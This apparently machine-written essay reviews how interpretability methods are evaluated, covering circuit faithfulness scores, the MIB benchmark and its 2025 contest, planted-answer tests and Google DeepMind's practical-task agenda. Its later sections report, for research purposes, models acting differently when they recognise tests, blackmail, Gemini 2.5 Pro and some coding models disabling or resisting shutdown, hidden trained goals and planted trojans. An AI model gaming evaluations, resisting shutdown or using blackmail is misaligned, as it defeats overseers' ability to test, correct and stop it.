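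The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the network has leads of 5 and 0.5 on two sentences and the circuit has leads of 4 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the network's gives 2.5/2.75, or 91%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 80% and 200%, which average to 140%. On real sentences, individual scores varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the network on average but not on many single sentences.

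Miller and colleagues also studied tiny networks that other researchers had compiled from a written program, so the right circuit should be known. One network reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections matters only because it carries each character's position, which is the same for every input. The connection therefore seems unnecessary when its activity is replaced with activity from another input, since nothing changes, but essential when its activity is replaced with zeros, which erases the position information.

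An earlier comparison of three search algorithms did not account for this. The algorithms looked for connections that mattered when their activity was replaced with activity from another input, while the answer key listed those that mattered when their activity was set to zero. When the key matched and all three algorithms worked on connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly. A circuit can therefore be right only for a stated way of removing the rest of the model. For IOI, the circuit must work out that a name should come next if the rest is set to zero, but not if it is set to its average over similar sentences, because that average already contains this information.

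### MIB and its two scores

*MIB* (2025), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes many of these choices. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. Besides IOI, the tasks are two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues kept only the pairs of model and task in which the model is right at least 75% of the time, and they gave every example a fixed counterfactual. Each task has a public test set and a private one, and the private IOI set uses names that don't appear in the public data.

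The benchmark has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for locating where a network represents a given concept. In the circuit track, the components are whole attention heads and the small processing networks between them, so the circuits are coarser than ones made of single neurons, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out. A contestant can submit an importance score for every connection, and the scoring program builds nine circuits from these scores, ranging in size from 0.1% to 50% of the network's connections.

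Earlier work had used faithfulness for two different aims, so Mueller and colleagues split it into two scores. Let f(Cₖ) be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction k of the connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

A higher CPR is better, without limit, while the best possible CMD is 0. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) gives the rule for approximating them, which joins the measured points with straight lines. The last point appears to be the whole network, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition. For three imaginary entries whose nine circuits all have the same faithfulness, the rule gives:

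| Faithfulness of all nine circuits | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than an empty circuit) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 (a perfect copy) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 (twice the network's effect) | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The entry with a faithfulness of 2 scores better than the perfect copy on CPR, but on CMD it scores worse than the perfect copy and no better than circuits that do nothing.

The same rule gives large circuits nearly all the weight. The circuit with half of the connections accounts for 40% of either score, and the whole network, which is the same for everyone, accounts for another 25%. The four smallest circuits, which a person would have the best chance of understanding, each have at most 1% of the connections and together account for 1.4% of the score.

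The highest CPR in the 2025 results is 3.20, for IOI in the model Gemma 2. Without the whole network's contribution to that score, the submitted circuits' faithfulness averages about 3.9. The score came from EAP-IG-inputs, a method that estimates the importance of each connection from gradients. The same method also has an excellent CMD of 0.04 on the same model and task. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because if faithfulness averages 3.20, its average distance from 1 must be at least 2.20.

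This happens because the benchmark builds different circuits for the two scores. According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), it chooses components for the CMD circuits by the size of their importance scores, ignoring the sign, so these circuits include strong components that work against the answer. A good CMD therefore doesn't show that a method can tell helpful components from harmful ones.

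Rewarding a higher CPR makes sense for finding the parts that help a model do a task, but less sense for measuring explanation. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a rival method, splits CPR into the area below a faithfulness of 1 and the area above it. Most of the lead of a method called MAttr on MIB came from the area above. On the paper's own tasks, MAttr had the best CPR for faithfulness and the worst CMD.

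### A contest with four teams

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a contest in 2025. Under the rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task*, contestants had from mid-May to 1 August, could submit twice a week, and received scores on the private test set. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that four teams entered ten methods, and that three of those teams entered eight of the methods in the circuit track.

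One team combined existing methods, and its best entry averaged the importance scores from four of them (ensembling). Another team improved the step that turns importance scores into a circuit. Because a connection could seem helpful on one sample of the training data and harmful on another, the team recalculated the scores on many resamples and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. It also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the most helpful connections. The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections.

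These are the three settings that both the ensembling team and the edge-selection team entered:

| Task and model | Score | Best listed baseline | Ensemble | Edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | CPR | 2.30 | 2.43 | 1.89 |
| IOI, GPT-2 | CMD | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen 2.5 | CPR | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| IOI, Qwen 2.5 | CMD | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | CPR | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.04 |
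| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | CMD | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The ensemble led on CPR in all three, but edge selection led on CMD for IOI. Arad and colleagues conclude that "there is no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the score.

They also write that all the submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines, which their results don't support. In the nine settings that anyone entered, at least one entry beat every listed baseline on CPR in five. On CMD, this happened in only three, each time by 0.01. The private multiple-choice test has 50 questions, so a difference that small could easily be luck. Some entries also did much worse than a baseline. The path method had a CMD of 0.57 for IOI in Qwen 2.5, where a baseline had 0.01, and edge selection had 0.45 for multiple choice in Llama 3.1, where a baseline had 0.09. The gains on CPR were larger, but in four of the five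 settings the best baseline was already above 1, so much of the improvement probably came from outperforming the network by a wider margin.

Arad and colleagues also note that they didn't compare how much computation the methods needed, and that many results are missing, perhaps because teams ran out of memory or time. The ensemble has scores for only three of the 11 combinations of task and model. The contest was also less independent than most, since two of its eight organisers, Arad and Belinkov, were on the edge-selection team.

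### Is the circuit with the better score the better circuit?

MIB includes one check against a known answer. InterpBench is a set of small networks that researchers trained to contain a circuit they had specified, and Arad and colleagues report how well some baselines recovered one (higher is better):

| Method | Recovery of the known circuit | CMD for IOI in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, replacing activity with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
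| EAP, replacing activity with counterfactuals | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, with counterfactuals | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

All three methods clearly beat random scores on both tests. But the method that recovered the known circuit best had by far the worst CMD of the three on GPT-2. MIB always uses counterfactuals when it scores a circuit, so a method that searches with counterfactuals has an advantage there, as Miller and colleagues would predict. InterpBench's networks differ from ordinary ones, and four rows are too few to establish a pattern. None of the contest entries has an InterpBench result, so we don't know whether their better scores came with better recovery of known circuits.

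In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of circuits of the same size in which the less accurate circuit had the higher faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the network's. They measured accuracy on four language-model tasks, mostly as the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the network's answer. Among circuits found by four search algorithms, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs fit this pattern, depending on the algorithm.

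This is less alarming than it sounds, because the accuracy measure also overwrites the rest of the network with activity from other prompts, so it isn't an independent measure of how the network works. And the less accurate circuits in these pairs were only one or two percentage points worse on average. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts with three replacements each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is three answers out of 300.

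Changing the replacement activity had a worse effect. Geng and colleagues compared altered versions of a published circuit for a task that asks for a year later than a given one. The measures disagreed about which circuit was better in 4.4% of pairs when faithfulness was computed with activity from other prompts, but in 53.4% when it was computed with zeros. When the measures disagreed using zeros, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was less accurate by 25.5 points on average.

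Geng and colleagues then took 100 wrong rankings and restored the network's own activity on some of the connections outside the circuits. This reversed 96 of the rankings, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 random selections for each pair, which makes a reversal easier to find, and judging the repair fairly would also require knowing how often it spoils a correct ranking. But the circuits didn't change, so the result is good evidence that a circuit's score depends partly on how well it tolerates the replacements.

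There may also be no single right circuit to find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task in which the model sees A B C D, later sees A B C, and should produce D. They varied only how common the copied words were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. When Makou and colleagues trained small networks that used different components for two rules, the same tests detected the difference.

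They also found that a lenient test can hide such problems. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just the connections the search selected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, addresses such problems by testing each circuit in six ways, one of which checks whether a search on different data finds the same circuit. These tests give a fuller picture of a circuit's reliability but don't explain what the circuit does. Contestants in MIB's circuit track submit numbers for connections and don't have to describe what any component computes, so a team could win without understanding the network any better than before. The contest has shown that researchers can find parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on narrow tasks, and that combining methods can raise the scores.

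### Locating a concept

MIB's other track comes closer to testing an explanation, because contestants must start from a concept the network is supposed to use. For facts about cities, the track uses RAVEL, also one of the evaluations in SAEBench. The scoring program takes the part of the network's activity that supposedly represents, for example, a city's country and replaces it with the corresponding part from another city. The score is the percentage of cases in which the answer changes as it should.

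Mueller and colleagues found that the entries of sparse autoencoders were no better for this than plain neurons, the single numbers in a network's activations. These are results for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers:

| Concept | Neurons | Autoencoder entries | Directions learned from examples | Best contest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 68 | 64 | 75 | 84 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 50 | 58 | 70 |
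| Language of a city | 58 | 55 | 63 | 72 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 66 | 58 | 77 | 81 |
| Carrying the one in addition | 47 | 38 | 54 | 53 |

Neurons beat autoencoders on average in all 12 comparisons that Arad and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. When only the best layer was counted, autoencoders led in three, by one point each. This agrees with the other comparisons in which autoencoders lost to simpler methods, but in those, as here, somebody had named the concept in advance.

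Only one team entered this track, with two methods that transform the activations in more flexible ways. Both did much better than the baselines on facts about cities but no better on carrying the one, the concept in the table that is most clearly a step in a calculation. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough transformation can find almost any concept, including one the network doesn't use, because the transformation can learn the concept itself. The simpler entry did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring. Arad and colleagues still ask for more checks that the concepts are in the model.

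The MIB leaderboard stayed open after the contest, but for 2026 the BlackboxNLP workshop announced a different kind of competition, the Reproducibility Challenge. Participants recheck published interpretability results against stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones, on other models and with other metrics. The organisers welcome negative results. Among other reasons, they cite work showing that several standard methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

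## Should interpretability research be run on benchmarks?

MIB gave interpretability researchers the kind of shared test that DARPA gave speech researchers in the 1980s. But nobody can check an account of a language model's inner workings the way DARPA's organisers could check a transcript against what the speaker had said. Some researchers think interpretability benchmarks have come too early, and others think the field badly needs them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has proposed judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks.

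### Measuring too early

Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is too young to rely on scores. A physicist can test general relativity against a rival theory with a single number because earlier work has narrowed the possibilities to a few. But a physicist in the 1800s could have taken very precise measurements of the Sun and still not learned that nuclear reactions power it, because nobody had thought of them. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to divide a network's activity into "features", so they may not know which number to look at.

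Olah and Jermyn describe a common kind of paper that defines a metric, claims that it tracks some interesting property and then measures it with great care. They call this "Cargo-Cult Science", the physicist Richard Feynman's name for work that imitates the outward form of science. Error bars show the precision of the measurement, but not whether the metric tracks the property. For example, the audit of SAEBench found a score that had almost no correlation with the true quality of a dictionary.

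Even a sensible number leaves out most of the data. Anscombe's quartet consists of four small data sets with nearly the same averages, spread and correlation, but they look obviously different on a graph. One is a loose upward trend and another is a smooth curve. The third is a straight line with one stray point, and in the fourth all but one of the points lie in a vertical line.

Olah and Jermyn would therefore start by looking closely at the network. They trust what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a fault of the instrument. Robert Hooke didn't need a significance test when he saw cells through a microscope. The pattern must also have no possible source other than the network. Some saliency maps look richly structured but mostly reproduce the input photograph.

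They concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" this way, and the field's history supports them. Inspection did reveal that Anthropic's tanh penalty had made features worse while improving their scores. But saliency maps had also convinced people who inspected them, until Adebayo and colleagues randomised the networks' weights and found that some of the maps hardly changed. Someone who reads only the texts that activate an entry can't see feature absorption, and researchers learned how common it was by measuring it. Close inspection may be the best way to find out what is worth measuring, but researchers still need to measure it.

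### Loose methods without a safety net

Benchmarks also let other machine learning researchers get away with loose methods. Someone who trains image classifiers can follow a hunch, skip the careful statistics and still make progress, because a bad idea usually gets a bad score and people drop it. Many interpretability researchers learned their habits in that environment. But they have no public score to show that a plausible account of a network is false, so people can go on believing a false account until somebody designs a test for it.

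In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how misleading plausible accounts can be. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, a chip whose design engineers understand completely. When they ran three video games on it and disabled its transistors one at a time, they found that some transistors were essential for only one game. Someone who didn't know the design might have announced a "Donkey Kong transistor", although each transistor does a simple electrical job unrelated to any particular game. Researchers who look for circuits in neural networks also disable components and see which tasks fail.

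This is an argument for more careful tests and against treating a higher score on an interpretability benchmark like a higher score on ImageNet. But it slightly overstates how reliable benchmarks have been in the rest of machine learning, where weak baselines and faulty coding tests also went unnoticed for a long time.

### Who decides what "interpretable" means?

Lotfi and colleagues object to benchmarks for a different reason. They say AI researchers used to ask whether machines can behave intelligently, but increasingly ask whether they can also be interpretable, safe and aligned with human values. The old question had standards that existed before anyone built a system. A photograph either contains a bird or doesn't, and the rules of Go are fixed. "Interpretable" has no such standard, so people have to argue about what it should mean, and they haven't agreed.

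A benchmark fixes one definition of what it measures. Lotfi and colleagues expect that if researchers start competing on a benchmark too soon, the field will advance towards whichever definition became popular first. They also warn that governments are starting to write benchmarks into regulation, where a bad definition would be much harder to change. They suggest that conferences rank papers in several ways and accept the best from each ranking, so that a paper with a new idea could get in without a better benchmark score.

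They consider the objection that vague goals need more measurement. They agree that the field needs metrics for interpretability and safety, but they don't want those metrics to decide which research survives until someone has checked that the metrics measure progress toward the real goals. For ordinary capabilities, they say, decades of experience have provided that check.

The argument works better for some parts of interpretability than for others. As Shanklin and colleagues argue, people have to choose what they mean when they say a classifier "used" a word. Once they have chosen, an experiment can settle whether a particular classifier used a particular word in that sense. The need to choose is a good reason to debate a benchmark's definitions before competing on it, but it doesn't show that such a benchmark can't work.

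Lotfi and colleagues also underestimate the harm their approach could do. They write that if they are wrong, the result is "some inefficiency". That may be true of most machine learning, but the harm could be much greater if an auditor relied on an untested interpretability method and approved a dangerous model.

### What researchers choose to show

Without a shared test, researchers choose their own examples and tend to pick flattering ones. Suppose a method makes 1% of neurons look meaningful by chance. In a network with 10,000 neurons, it will produce about 100 impressive pictures, more than enough for a paper. Published pictures of what a neuron responds to tend to be clearer than a random sample. If the field compares methods by their best examples, it will favour methods that occasionally do very well over ones that usually do fairly well.

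Researchers also choose the task. In Wang and colleagues' account, GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects roughly by finding all the names so far, discarding any that occur twice and outputting the one left. But suppose Alice tells Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and then Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the rule gives "Alice", whereas GPT-2 Small correctly answers "Charlie". The account may be right for the sentences Wang's team studied, but it doesn't explain how the model handles indirect objects in general.

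Finding part of a network that can perform a task is also easier than it sounds. Researchers have produced working image classifiers from networks with random weights just by removing connections. So a circuit that performs a task is only weak evidence that the whole network performs it the same way.

A benchmark fixes the cases in advance and compares every method with the same baselines. It could test whether a method helps people predict how a network will respond to new inputs, change the network's behaviour, or replace the network with a simpler program. None of these tests requires anyone to judge whether an explanation feels right. AxBench tested steering methods this way and found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple average of activations, which a collection of good examples would not have shown.

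Benchmark organisers also choose their tasks. Mueller and colleagues, who created MIB, call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important" and want its creators to make that claim openly. This answers part of Lotfi and colleagues' objection, because a published definition is easier to dispute than the unstated preferences behind someone's choice of examples. But competition on a leaderboard creates its own incentives, and one of MIB's metrics rewards circuits that outperform the network they are supposed to explain.

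### Planting the answer

Organisers can get around the missing answer key by training a network to contain a known circuit. InterpBench starts from a short program and assigns each of its steps to part of a small network. Suppose the program counts the x's in a text and reports whether the count is even. InterpBench runs the network on two texts, copies the activity of the counting part from the second run into the first, and trains the network to answer as if the first text had the second text's count. It also swaps the activity of parts that should play no role and trains the network to ignore the change. After enough training, researchers know which circuit a search method should find.

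The 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition used an ImageNet-scale image classifier. Its organisers had planted trojans, hidden rules that make the classifier give a chosen wrong label whenever a picture contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch. Contestants had to help paid online workers identify the triggers. They beat the previous record, but helping the workers do this reliably remained difficult.

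This approach is difficult because researchers don't know which algorithm a network has learned if they train it in the ordinary way. They can force it to learn a particular algorithm, but the resulting network may be unlike any that people use. The algorithm may also be too easy to be a good test. Anyone who can write a task as a short program can probably guess the explanation before looking inside the network, whereas people mostly use neural networks for problems they don't know how to program.

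This problem is less serious for trojans because organisers can plant them with fairly ordinary training on doctored pictures. But the answer key then covers only which trigger leads to which label, not how the classifier detects the trigger, so it can't be used to test a claim about a circuit. Faults that arise by accident may also be harder to find than planted ones.

Planted answers are therefore better for ruling methods out than for approving them. A method that can't find a simple circuit planted in a small network probably won't do better in a large one, but finding it doesn't show that the method works on networks without planted answers.

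### Google DeepMind's practical tests

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a different kind of test. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now starts from a safety goal, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Nobody can study those models yet, so the team picks a proxy task for a current model, such as suppressing this behaviour in one that already shows it.

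The team says it was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made on complete reverse-engineering. It also came to distrust technical scores while working on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of its 2024. Some new designs reconstructed a model's activations more accurately, but nobody knew how to interpret the remaining error or how small it had to be. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did reveal things nobody had been looking for, such as entries that respond to people or places the model has learned facts about. The team still finds them useful for discovery, but not enough to justify the field's investment in them.

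The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also used it in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for alignment, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

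A score had stopped measuring what it was supposed to measure, and an interpretability method helped expose the problem. The 8% is less certain, because the subtracted direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, which could have caused the rise. Google DeepMind points this out but doubts it happened. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it resort to blackmail. If researchers picked whichever direction produced the most misbehaviour, they would be selecting for the result they wanted to find. They need to choose the direction by how well it suppresses awareness of the test, and only then measure misbehaviour.

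Practical tasks can also test researchers' understanding. In one project supervised by the team, two researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with the ordinary model it was built from. The models differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and return to an earlier step. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

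The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a list of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt said that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation may not apply to other models, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

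### Keeping a proxy task honest

The team acknowledges that Goodhart's law applies to its own tasks, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Suppose a test contains 100 lies and the model admits 90 of them in its written reasoning:

| Detector | Admitted lies caught | Other lies caught | Score on the test | Score on a model that never admits lying |
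|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for admissions | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0% |
| Looks for other signs | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |

A team that trusted the test score would choose the useless detector. Google DeepMind therefore tells researchers to keep asking how a method could do well on the task but fail at the goal, to try the method on different data, and to change the task if it no longer serves the goal. It also asks them to state results in terms that don't depend on interpretability. For example, a measured change in how often a model resorts to blackmail is better evidence than the label on a dictionary entry.

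The team's advice allows researchers in exploratory projects to pick the proxy task after seeing their findings, which makes it easier for them to fool themselves. Suppose a worthless method has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any given task, and a researcher tries 20 tasks. The chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is the same problem as picking flattering examples of neurons, except that researchers are picking tasks. They could reduce it by reporting every task they tried, or by repeating the successful one on a fresh model.

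The team seems aware of the danger in at least one case. Some dictionary entries changed whether a model answered a question or said "I don't know". The team notes that there are many ways to cheat at finding something with this effect, but it found the result interesting because its search for the entries had made no reference to refusing to answer, so the behaviour could serve as a test.

The team also praises an auditing game in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, not knowing the goal, tried to discover it. The goal was another planted answer, and the investigators could search a data set that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The team doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal.

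For open-ended exploration, the Google DeepMind team prefers real models to ones built for an experiment, which may have odd features that don't generalise. A commenter on the team's post argues that future systems will differ so much from current ones that an artificial model may resemble them more closely. For example, researchers can sometimes get a current model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer. A more capable model might detect this trick, and researchers can already train a model to detect it. How researchers resolve the dilemma about planted answers therefore depends partly on whether they want to imitate today's models or later ones.

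### Can anyone tell when a proxy has failed?

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review of the proposal, supports the change of direction but finds a central gap, which is that the team never explains how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its goal. The criticism is fair, because the advice to question one's own task encourages a good habit but doesn't provide a way to detect this failure.

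A complete solution may be impossible, since the goal concerns models that don't exist yet. Researchers could use several tasks and check whether the results disagree, or hold one task back until the end, as Kaggle does with its private test data. A held-back set of unadmitted lies would have shown that the detector in the table was useless. But somebody would have had to think of unadmitted lies first, and every task that runs on current models could become misleading at once. Benchmarks have the same weakness, and it is often harder to correct there because organisers who change a task lose the comparison with earlier scores, whereas a small team can drop a bad task in an afternoon.

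*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, warns that practical tests could crowd out work on understanding models. It distinguishes measures of how well researchers understand a model from measures of how well they can change what it does. The second kind compares researchers who work with a model's internals against people who simply write a better prompt, which takes fewer resources. The post predicts that projects will survive by improving a metric, and that nobody will ask separately whether we learned anything from them.

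The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic warned that the translator could describe structure that isn't in the activations, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation. The post concludes that the method may fail on both scoreboards. But the warning doesn't show how often these failures happen, and one method isn't enough to show that metrics are driving out research on understanding. Sparse autoencoders are better evidence for the post's worry, because Google DeepMind cut back on them while still calling them a powerful tool for discovery. But the experiment with the word "Wait" was a practical test of understanding, so the two scoreboards don't always conflict.

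Other critics defend research without an immediate use. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that the field is still making progress towards fully understanding networks, and cites increasingly simple circuits that closely match what a network does. That evidence depends partly on faithfulness scores, which can change depending on how researchers disable the rest of the network. A commenter on the DeepMind post points out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be used for. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But the team thinks a few more interpretability researchers should move towards practical problems, because most already prefer undirected research.

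Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, explores more freely and finds practical tests useful mainly at the end. Its project on a chatbot's "assistant" character began with a month or two of trying things without a clear aim, and led to the question of whether strengthening one direction in the activations would make the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started with a task. But it also attributes the group's success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.
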